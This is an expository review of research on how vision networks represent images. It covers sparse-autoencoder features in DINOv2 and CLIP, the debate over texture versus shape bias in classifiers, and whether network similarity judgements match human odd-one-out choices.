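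Classification used the widest range of features, including many for objects and their parts. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. This activation disappeared when Fel and colleagues removed the animal from the picture, so the feature was not simply detecting background. They call these "Elsewhere" features and interpret them as a form of negation, meaning roughly "there is a rabbit, but not in this patch".

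A simpler explanation is that attention copies information about the rabbit into the vectors for other patches. Either way, the feature depends on the rabbit, but a map of its activation would suggest that it responds to grass. This is a problem for any method, such as Network Dissection, that labels a feature by where it is active.

For segmentation, which means assigning each part of a picture to a category, all of the 50 most important features followed outlines. They were active along animals' ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. These features are geometric because they respond to a boundary whatever object it belongs to.

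Estimating depth used three main groups of features in DINOv2, which had not been trained on depth. One group responded to converging lines, another to shadows and gradual changes in light, and the third to places where fine texture meets coarse, much like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues separated the groups by altering pictures, for example blurring them to suppress shadows or filtering them to emphasise perspective lines.

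The same layer contains features for both rabbits and outlines, and which ones matter depends on the task. Hundreds of other features were active only on registers, which are extra vectors that don't belong to any patch. These features seemed to respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting or wide-angle lens distortion.

Lighting is easier to test than most properties because an experimenter can control it. To study DINOv3, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun. One block's strength followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object at every height of the sun, and another's followed the amount of cast shadow. Both blocks were active for all twelve models, so they can't depend on which object is shown.

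They found these blocks by ranking all the blocks on the same renderings, so a good fit is less surprising. The renderings also don't show whether the first block responds to illumination or just to bright surfaces. Comparing a white teapot in dim light with a black one in strong light would help distinguish the two.

### How local the features of CLIP are

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tried to measure how much of an image affects a CLIP feature's activation, since a feature labelled "dog" may respond mainly to fur. For each SAE feature, they took the five photographs that activated it most and cut two overlapping crops from each, shifted by one patch. The patches in the overlap had identical pixels in both crops, but their positions within the crop and some of their surroundings differed. They classed a feature as local if it stayed active on the same patches, and as dependent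 on context if its activation moved elsewhere.

In the smallest of three CLIP models, 17,329 of 24,576 features were local. Removing them lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% and a segmentation score from 25.9 to 11.7. Removing the context-dependent features slightly raised both scores. But in the model with the highest input resolution, removing the local features raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the remaining features were enough for classification.

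In these examples, the distinction between local and context-dependent features doesn't match the one between textures and whole objects. The local features tended to have consistent top images and to mark particular objects or attributes. The context-dependent features were more diffuse, and some of their top images had little in common. The score also measures only whether the activation stays in place, so a feature that used a dog's whole outline but was always active on its head would count as local, just like a fur detector.

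### Checking features against human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAE features on bird photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as "striped belly". For each attribute, they looked for a group of up to three features that were active on the photographs with that label. Groups matched the attributes better than single features did, which suggests that an SAE can split one concept over several directions, as a network can spread one over several units.

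Even the groups did much worse than linear classifiers trained with the labels on the same CLIP activations. The activations therefore contained information about bellies that the SAE had not fully isolated. Failing to find a concept in an SAE's dictionary, like failing to find it in single units, is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, to separate it from whatever appears with it. For example, the generator might turn a plain belly into a striped one while keeping the rest of the bird, its pose and the background the same. The features matched to "striped" should then switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off.

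The score is the net share of pairs in which the added attribute's features switch on, minus the net share for the removed attribute's features. If the first is 0.3 and the second is −0.2, because the removed attribute's features switch off more often than on, the score is 0.5.

For one common type of SAE, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better but responded worse to the edits. A larger dictionary contains more directions, so one is more likely to fit the labels by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

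The method counts a feature as active whenever its strength is above zero, the same strict rule that made the bus units look poor. It uses this rule to penalise features whose weak and strong activations mean different things.

### A bench feature that is active on grass

Some dictionary features are active on image patches that seem unrelated. In Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, an SAE feature that best matched a park bench was also active on patches of grass. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* attributes such errors to low-level similarities between patches. On its measure of how consistently a feature keeps one meaning, layer 15 features scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text.

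The paper's remedy is to group patches that are close together and attend to each other, and to train the SAE so that each feature covers a whole group and different groups use different features. In layer 15, this raised the average overlap between features and coherent regions from 0.516 to 0.594.

The feature's activity on grass may be correct and its label wrong, as with the spoon that activated a supposed dog-head unit. If the network has a feature for some texture that benches and grass share, an SAE feature that is active on both describes the network correctly. Training the SAE to keep its features within object boundaries would then make the feature tidier but its description of the network less accurate.

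### Whether the method creates what it finds

The bench illustrates a general objection to dictionaries, which is that their features may reflect the assumptions of the method as much as the network. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, show how this can happen. Take a simple SAE that measures each feature's strength by projecting x onto the same direction it uses for the reconstruction. In the earlier example, leaves at strength 2 with fur at strength 1 give x = (1.2, 2.6). Projecting x onto the leaf direction gives

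0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 2.8,

which is too high by 0.8, because the fur direction overlaps with the leaf direction. The measurement is right only if directions that are active together are at right angles, so training pushes them that way whether or not the network's own features overlap. SAEs with more freedom, such as separate directions for measuring and reconstructing, can keep the overlap. Costa and Tolooshams confirmed these effects on a language model and on pictures of handwritten digits, but not on a large vision model.

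Coherent top images are weak evidence against this objection. Klindt and colleagues found that cluster directions scored higher than units even in untrained networks. Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's activations for 1.3 million images of pure noise, then showed CLIP ordinary photographs. Many features had top images from closely related categories, although the SAEs had not been trained on activations from photographs.

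Suresh and colleagues conclude that CLIP itself imposes familiar categories on noise. To rule out features that exist only in the SAE, they added a feature's direction to CLIP's activations for 32 unrelated pictures. For some features, CLIP then assigned all 32 to the feature's category, so its later layers evidently use such a direction as evidence of that category. But these directions were also active on noise, so their activity doesn't guarantee that a picture contains anything from the category.

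In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues respond to the objection that every such method is a hypothesis about how activations arise. They reply that researchers can't avoid making assumptions but can compare them. In artificial data with known components, block-sparse featurizers recovered 93 to 97% of each component's variance, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%. However, the data were built as sums of low-dimensional shapes, as the method assumes, so this result shows only that the method works when its assumption is true. Its shorter descriptions of DINOv3 activations are better evidence because nobody designed those activations to suit the method.

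Good reconstruction alone doesn't show which assumption is right. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that the SAE's directions were more clustered than the usual theory predicts and that three features, all encoding position, were active across the whole dataset. They propose that each vector is a sum of several blends of reference points, with each blend placing a patch within one category, such as rabbit among animals, brown among colours or fluffy among textures. In a preliminary test, blends of ten reference points per image reconstructed the vectors as well as the SAE did.

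The edited bird images provide a check that doesn't depend on reconstruction. Klotz and colleagues ran the same tests on an SAE with random weights. An existing score, based on how similar a feature's top images are, barely distinguished the random SAE from trained ones. But the random SAE's response to the edits was close to zero, far below that of the trained SAEs. At least some trained features therefore respond to a change in the attribute itself, and the SAE's design alone can't explain that.

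## Texture, local shape and global shape in classification

A network can represent something without using it to choose a label, since different tasks can use different features, as they do in DINOv2. For classifiers, researchers have mostly compared three visual cues: texture, such as fur; local shape, the contours of a part such as an ear; and global shape, the arrangement of the parts. Even global shape is geometric, since a bronze statue can have the shape of a cat without being one. But people rely on global shape heavily, so a network that doesn't use it is likely to make mistakes that people wouldn't.

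### Cats with elephant skin

For several years the usual view was that networks classify images by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which texture and shape conflict. They made them with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. In one example, elephant skin fills the outline of a cat. Neither "cat" nor "elephant" is strictly correct, but people nearly always choose the label that matches the shape. For the cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

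The full test had 1,280 of these pictures in 16 categories, including bear, bottle and clock. Geirhos and colleagues made them from photographs of objects and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of pictures classified by shape and n_t the number classified by texture. Any other answer drops out. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

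The team had also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But these networks had trained on photographs, so they might fail on a black shape just because it is unfamiliar. The team therefore used pictures with conflicting cues, which look more like photographs.

The bias depends heavily on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60%, compared with 76% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%.

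### Labels from small patches

Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to make a network learn global shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed this by building networks that cannot use it. Their BagNets are modified ResNet-50s that process an image only in patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet scores each patch for every class and averages the scores over the image. The positions of the patches therefore don't affect the result, and an image of five loose wheels can score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

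The BagNet with 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of a standard input image, had the correct label among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%.

Because the patch scores add up, anyone can see which patches decided a label. The evidence for flamingos came from their beaks, and the evidence for grooms from the place where a suit meets a neck. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a green background, because anglers hold it up for the camera. All of these features are local, but a beak or a finger isn't a texture in the everyday sense.

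Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work like BagNets. They scrambled pictures in a way that kept local patterns but destroyed their arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. They also covered several squares of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effect of covering them all is the sum of the separate effects, provided the squares are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for squares more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks did not. This suggests that BagNets model VGG-16 fairly well, but are less accurate models of its successors.

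### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test with conflicting cues on several grounds. The elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, so a network that adds up local evidence gets much more evidence for the elephant. The "texture" also includes colours and pieces of contour. The people taking the test clicked on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

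A more basic objection is that the test measures which cue determines the answer when two disagree. In ordinary photographs the cues agree, and a network may depend heavily on a cue that it would not follow in a conflict. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured the share of accuracy that remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a six-by-six grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from a list of words.

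| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .97 | .76 | .98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50, standard training | .83 | .28 | .80 | .92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | .94 | .62 | .87 | .95 |
| Vision transformer | .93 | .64 | .92 | .98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | .96 | .76 | .95 | .98 |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% when the grid was fine. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. The same network with a modern training recipe kept 62%, so much of the weakness comes from training. CLIP's results were almost the same as people's. The pattern also depends on the subject matter, with networks trained on medical images relying more on colour and those trained on satellite and aerial images relying more on texture.

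These results fit the BagNets better than the two titles suggest. The pieces in the six-by-six grid are about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window can sit in 37 × 37 = 1,369 positions relative to that grid, and it fits inside one piece in only 25 of them. In the three-by-three grid, it fits in about a third of the positions. A network that used only local features of this size would therefore also lose most of its evidence in the fine grid and much less in the coarse one. The fine grid also destroys the global arrangement and adds more artificial edges, so the .28 doesn't measure local shape alone.

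The alterations also differ in strength. By Burgert's measurements, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the fine grid left only 18% of the shape. The network may have performed better on the smoothed images because they lost less texture than the gridded images lost shape.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different scales and positions, without using a neural network. They then calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

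SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the SDI is .25. They reduced texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by bending the picture as if it were printed on rubber, and compared the two at equal SDI. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert's conclusion.

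The matching is an improvement, but Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. Gaussian blur smears the edges that Burgert's filter keeps, so it removes small contours along with texture. Bending leaves local shape recognizable, so a bent eye still looks like an eye. A network that relied on local shape would therefore suffer more from the blur than from the bending, which is what they found. The SDI also depends on the chosen measurements, as they acknowledge, and they fitted it to the same 800 clean pictures that serve as its baseline. Their result is good evidence that small-scale detail matters to these networks, but it does little to show whether that detail is texture or local shape.

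### A ratio that hides recognition

A further problem is that the shape-bias score does not measure how many pictures a network recognises. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary networks. One classifies 8% of the pictures by shape and 2% by texture, and the other 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of .8, although the first recognises almost nothing. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising textures, even if its use of shape has not improved.

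Measured shape bias also depends on the list of permitted answers. A network whose top three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog counts as answering "cat" if rabbit isn't on the list. Kim and colleagues tested many convolutional networks on the pictures with conflicting cues. When any answer was allowed, the networks named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% without the list and 40% with it.

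People often can't recognise the pictures either, as Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2018. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape in some pictures and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if people agree no more than by chance. Kappa was .73 for shape but only .29 for texture.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows the cues separately. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Agreement rose to .98 for shape and .80 for texture. The network can give any answer. Its sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in its ranking. If the correct labels for three images come first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is (1 +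 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or .58. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

On this test ResNet-50 has a texture preference of .49, almost exactly balanced between texture and shape, compared with .77 on the old test. Among 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny malicious changes in their input images, strongly raised shape bias on the old test but had no significant effect on texture preference on the new one, and it didn't increase sensitivity to shape or texture.

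Kim and colleagues judge their test partly by whether it gives the results they expected, such as a higher shape preference after training meant to encourage the use of shape. This is reasonable for a new test, but it makes agreement with those expectations weaker evidence. The test also compares different categories, so a network that recognises clocks by shape and strawberries by texture gets a balanced score. That score does not show which cue the network uses for dogs, where both are available.

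### The same patches in two arrangements

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested global shape without pitting it against texture. They generated pairs of pictures, each pair made from one set of 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Counting local patterns can't distinguish the two pictures, except by the patterns that form where patches meet.

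The pictures come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, Doshi and colleagues had the model predict the noise twice, once for each arrangement. They moved the second prediction's patches back to their places in the first arrangement, added the two predictions and removed the result from the image. Each step therefore moved the image towards both animals.

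A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would give 1/81, or about 1.2%.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captions | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without either | 84.1% | 61.11% |
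| BagNet-33 | 61.28% | 5.5% |

The first two networks have the same basic design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but the one trained on captions recognised more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a network can use global shape. DINOv2's score shows that a network can learn to use global shape without captions.

Some of the gap could come from the pictures' style, which looks like black paint on grey. Captioned pictures from the web probably include more paintings than ImageNet does. But a network that failed only because of the style should also fail on ordinary paintings of a wolf, which would be easy to check.

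Doshi and colleagues tested networks trained on repainted pictures, networks with adversarial training, and networks in which only the most active units in each layer pass on their output. All had a much higher shape bias than their ordinary counterparts but about the same Configural Shape Scores. Across the 86 networks in the study, shape bias and Configural Shape Score had a correlation of .64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other.

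The BagNets' low scores suggest that patterns at the seams between patches aren't enough. But that control rules out only features up to 33 pixels wide, and a larger one could span two neighbouring patches without covering the whole animal. A second experiment addressed this by restricting attention in vision transformers. DINOv2 divides the image into its own grid of 16 by 16 patches. When Doshi and colleagues let each patch in a middle layer attend only to patches at most one or two steps away, the score collapsed. When they blocked attention to nearby patches instead, it hardly changed. Limiting attention to nearby patches had less effect on the supervised ViT-B/16, which had less of this ability to begin with.

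The effect was weaker in early and late layers. This suggests that DINOv2 first processes patches locally, then reinterprets them using distant patches, and finally collects the results. Doshi and colleagues found a similar change by comparing activations in EVA-CLIP, another network trained with captions. In its early layers, the activations for a wolf and an elephant made of the same patches were more alike than those for two different wolves, but in its late layers the two wolves' activations were more alike. ResNet-50 did not show this reversal.

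### Training with an infant's eyesight

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and altered networks' training pictures to match. Each pass through the training set corresponded to one or more months of life. Early pictures were blurred and nearly grey. To simulate poor contrast vision, they split each picture into components, from broad gradations to fine detail, and deleted those weaker than a threshold that fell with simulated age. All the tests used normal, sharp pictures.

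An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures, had a shape bias of .34. Three versions of the developmental diet raised it to .70, .83 and .90. The mildest version also improved accuracy, from 63% to 65%, while the middle one lowered it by about four percentage points. Presenting the same alterations in random order produced a lower shape bias, so the effect depends on their order as well as their variety.

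Blur contributed little, although most earlier work of this kind had concentrated on it. Simulating only the development of sharpness gave a shape bias of .41, compared with .73 for contrast alone and .85 for all three together. Lu and colleagues explain that weak components mostly carry texture, even when they are coarse, while strong ones carry an object's overall structure.

Kim and colleagues criticise the test that produced these scores, so a second test is more informative. It uses pictures of scenes whose elements together form a familiar shape, as clouds can form a face. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.71% of cases, and the version with the strongest developmental diet did so in 36.21%. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures reached only 14.32% despite its high shape bias. Large general-purpose models scored at most 21%, though the ones tested, such as GPT-4o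 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

This improvement in global shape is mostly absent from the networks trained on repainted pictures, but even the best network missed the shape nearly two-thirds of the time. *The Shape of Events* (2026) also combines tests. Its edge-based training method raised shape bias, and the resulting network lost accuracy faster than the original network when the picture was cut into smaller and smaller pieces and shuffled. Together, the two results are better evidence than the bias score alone, but the paper still describes only a shift in preference.

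### Silhouettes and hidden outlines

Research from 2026 still finds that networks are poor at recognizing objects from outlines alone. In *BareBones* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen2-VL 7B fell from 79% to 55% on one set of objects when silhouettes replaced photographs, and LLaVA 1.5 13B fell from 70% to 39%. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes an *iScience* study, led by Biyu He of New York University, in which more than 200 networks consistently did worse than people when only global shape was available.

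*BareBones* attributes the drop to a reliance on texture. But filling an outline with black also removes the eyes, joints and other interior contours, so a network that relied on local shape would also do worse. The exception in *BareBones*, thin objects such as wires and combs, fits either explanation because these objects have almost no interior to lose. The networks may also do worse because silhouettes are unfamiliar to them.

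A network that performs poorly on silhouettes may still have information about outlines. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of 25 vision transformers to tell whether a patch belonged to the main object or the background. The study then replaced all the textures in the pictures with random ones, and many of the classifiers stayed about as accurate without retraining. They also worked on abstract shapes, tending to treat surrounded and bulging regions as the object.

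The largest drops were mostly in networks trained to recognise objects, and the BagNets show how well local features can predict object labels. Separating an object from its background is a different task from naming it, so a network could detect a cat's outline and still use its fur to classify it.

### What counts as texture

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "texture". Geirhos and colleagues used the word for any region whose statistics are the same throughout, and said this included a picture filled with bottles. Under Burgert and colleagues' definitions, the contour of each bottle is local shape, and texture is repetition and fine surface detail. Kim and colleagues require a texture to look the same in small patches of different sizes, as a honeycomb does.

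The methods for making textures differ just as much. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compares three. The first matches statistics of two-by-two blocks of black and white pixels, which leaves no recognisable content. The second matches a fixed set of measurements of patterns at several scales. The third matches correlations between the units of VGG-19, a network trained to classify objects, and its textures keep most of the meaning of the original image. If some of the network's units respond to windows or eyes, the "texture" will include windows and eyes. Style transfer and Brendel and Bethge's scrambling use methods closely related to the third.

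The shape cue in the pictures with conflicting cues is also less global than the word "shape" suggests. Kim and colleagues found that the categories networks recognised by shape in those pictures were mostly the ones they recognised in edge drawings, and bore little relation to the ones they recognised as silhouettes. The original experiment may therefore have put two sets of local features in conflict.

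A network that recognises objects mainly by parts about 30 pixels wide, such as eyes and beaks, would call the cat with elephant texture an elephant, because style transfer repaints the parts. Smoothing surfaces would reduce its accuracy little if the edges stayed sharp, but cutting the image into a fine grid would break up most of the parts. Blur would reduce its accuracy more than bending would. It would do well on clean pictures of shapes with their internal contours, and usually fail the anagrams. The standard ResNet-50 behaves much like this. Its Configural Shape Score of 17% is well above BagNet-33's, so it probably also uses some larger arrangements of parts. Running Burgert's and Jiang's tests on BagNet-33 would be a simple way to check this explanation.

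On that reading, the 2018 result correctly showed that standard convolutional networks depend on local features far more than people do, but calling those features texture was wrong, or at least misleading. The result is also a poor guide to newer networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds a preference for texture in standard networks, but a shift towards shape when language guides the training. CLIP comes close to people when one cue is missing, and SigLIP and DINOv2 recognise most of the anagrams. Doing so does not require these networks to ignore texture. In experiments by de Paolis and colleagues, the activations of vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, were better than those of VGG-19 at predicting how well people tell textures apart.

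## How features determine which images count as similar

When shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both people and vision networks pick the cake as the odd one out. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most networks pick the cat. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) attributes the networks' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

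Cognitive scientists have used this odd-one-out task for decades to find out which things people consider alike. When a network is given three arbitrary pictures, its answer depends on how much each of its features counts relative to the others. Classification doesn't test this. A classifier can label foxes and cats correctly without any feature for what they have in common, because training penalises only wrong labels.

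### Dot products and weights

A network doesn't take the test itself. Researchers run each picture through it, record the activations of a late layer and calculate similarities from them. A common measure is the dot product, which multiplies two pictures' values for each feature and adds up the results:

x · y = Σ x_i y_i

The dot product is large when the same features are strong in both pictures. Of the three pictures, the pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the third is the odd one out.

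Take a network with just two features, "red" and "animal":

| Picture | Red | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 3 | 0 |
| Ladybird | 3 | 2 |
| Brown beetle | 0 | 2 |

The fire engine and the ladybird have a dot product of 3 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 9. The ladybird and the beetle have 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, and the fire engine and the beetle have 0. The beetle is therefore the odd one out. Dividing every "red" value by three changes the dot products to 1, 4 and 0, which makes the fire engine the odd one out.

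Both features still respond to the same pictures, and only the scale of one has changed. The scale enters each product twice, so shrinking "red" to a third divides its contribution by nine. The answer changes when the scale drops below two-thirds, since 9 × (2/3)² = 4. A person and a network could therefore have the same features at different scales and differ on which images count as similar. Likewise, a network that picks the cat as the odd one out may have a good feature for mammals that other features outweigh.

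Many researchers divide the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives the cosine similarity, so that a picture doesn't seem similar to others just because its activations are strong. Suppose "red" is still at a third of its scale, but the fire engine now fills the whole picture and its "red" value rises from 1 to 5. Its dot product with the ladybird is then 5, more than the 4 for the two insects, so the beetle becomes the odd one out again. The cosines, however, stay at .45 for the fire engine and the ladybird and .89 for the two insects. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used the cosine because it nearly always matched people's choices about as well as the dot product or better.

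### Dimensions behind people's choices and a network's

Researchers can infer a person's features from their choices, though they can't record those features directly as they can a network's activations. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used the same procedure to infer features from choices for both people and VGG-16.

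The human data were 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects, from the public THINGS collection. For VGG-16, Mahner and colleagues used 13 pictures of each object, or 24,102 in total. They took the activations of the 4,096 units in the layer just before the output and used dot products to calculate the odd one out in 20 million random triplets.

The procedure then looks for a short list of numbers for each picture, called its dimensions, that predicts these choices. If S_ab is the dot product of pictures a and b on these dimensions, the probability that they form the most similar pair among i, j and k is

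p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

With dot products of 9, 4 and 0, for example, the probability that the beetle is the odd one out is .993. The procedure adjusts all the values to make the observed choices as probable as possible. No value can be negative, and the procedure favours zeros, so each picture is described by a few properties that add together. It started with 150 dimensions and dropped those that mattered to hardly any objects, which left 68 for people and 70 for the network. The human dimensions accounted for 83% of the variance in similarity, which is 91% of what the noise in the data allows. The network's dimensions accounted for 84% of the variance.

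Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, mixed or unclear after looking at pictures with high values on it. A semantic dimension concerns what a thing is or what people know about it, such as whether it is food or technology. The experts came from the researchers' laboratory but did not know which dimensions came from people. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements.

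Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people, while VGG-16 relied mostly on visual dimensions, such as "green" or "stringy", and mixed ones, such as "green and organic". Some visual dimensions were for round, boxy or tube-like things, so a network with a low shape bias can still have features for simple shapes. The experts found a similar pattern in four other networks, and in VGG-16 the visual dominance was even stronger in earlier layers. CLIP had a smaller visual bias than the others, but training on captions did not remove that bias.

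### An animal dimension that includes cages

Many of the network's dimensions seemed at first to match their labels. Heat maps showed that each one responded to the relevant part of a picture. Mahner and colleagues also used an image generator to make pictures with very high values on a dimension, and these pictures fitted its label. Changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly affected the dimensions that it should.

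The network's dimensions, however, differed from people's when compared directly. Even the best-matched pairs, which had correlations of up to .80, diverged on particular pictures. On a dimension related to animals, the network gave high values to cages, mesh and some natural objects, and very low values to some animal pictures that scored high on the human dimension. Another dimension, for string-like things, also included objects unlike string, perhaps because it responded to anything thin and curvy.

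Cages often appear with animals in photographs, and fine mesh may also resemble fur or scales. Either way, the label "animal" fits the pictures people would notice first but fails for others, as "dog head" did for unit 143. The earlier tests missed this because they did not look for everything else that raises the dimension's value. The experts' ratings have the same weakness because they relied on pictures with high values, so some of the network's dimensions that the experts called semantic may be less semantic than they appeared.

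Across all pairs of objects, the network's similarities correlated with people's at .55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variance in the other. Capturing 95% of this agreement took 40 of the network's dimensions, so it did not come from a few good matches.

Mahner and colleagues also examined which dimensions each choice depended on by removing them one at a time and recalculating the probabilities. In the example with the fire engine, removing "animal" leaves the beetle as the odd one out, but removing "red" cuts the beetle's probability from .993 to .018, so the choice depends on "red". They did this for 10 million triplets. In a sizeable share of them, people and VGG-16 made the same choice using very different dimensions, so agreement on choices overstates agreement on features. A person might group the tapir with the sheep because both are animals, while a network might do so because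 of the grass behind them.

The dot product counts every unit equally, whereas the output layer calculates each class's score with its own set of weights. A visual feature that varies a lot between pictures will therefore dominate the similarities even if it barely affects the score for "dog". So the visual dominance isn't enough to support Mahner and colleagues' interpretation that it reflects how the network solves its classification task.

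It is also unclear whether people differ from networks when recognising objects rather than comparing them. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, may recognise objects mainly by visual means. Someone choosing an odd one out has time to consider what the objects are for, and can draw on knowledge that VGG-16 was never given. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention an experiment by Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner, who calculated similarities between images from networks and from human brain activity. Either set of similarities could be used to identify the odd one out when it belonged to a different category, but neither distinguished natural pictures from scrambled ones.

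Mahner and colleagues reply that the network would still be a poor model of the mental representations people use to judge similarity. That seems right, but it is a narrower claim, because a network could be a reasonable model of how people see a cat even if it is a poor model of how they decide that a cat is more like a fox than a starfish.

### How much reweighting recovers

If a network has the right features at the wrong strengths, changing the strengths should bring its choices closer to people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by multiplying each picture's activations by a matrix W before comparing them. The similarity of x and y becomes

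(Wx) · (Wy) = xᵀ(WᵀW)y

Any matrix of the form WᵀW stretches or shrinks the activation space along some set of perpendicular directions. The transformation therefore does what shrinking "red" did, except that each direction can combine many units. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose W to maximize the probability of people's choices on THINGS, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on held-out pictures.

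People disagree about many triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. The researchers who collected the data estimated, from 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets, that no method could match more than about 67% of individual choices. Guessing would match 33%. After the transformation, all the networks trained on captions, and a very large classifier trained on a private collection of pictures, matched between 60% and 61.5%. The same W also improved agreement with two other sets of human data, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so it must have captured something more general than the answers to one test.

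This is good evidence that these networks contain much of the information people use and that it is easy to extract. It does not show that the networks use the information in the same proportions for anything else.

The remaining gap varied by concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by the human dimension that best explained each choice. Food and animal concepts were easy to recover from the networks' activations, but sports equipment and things associated with royalty were much harder, especially for networks trained on ImageNet. The ranking of networks also depended on the concept. Networks trained on captions generally did well, but before the transformation they were among the worst for vehicles.

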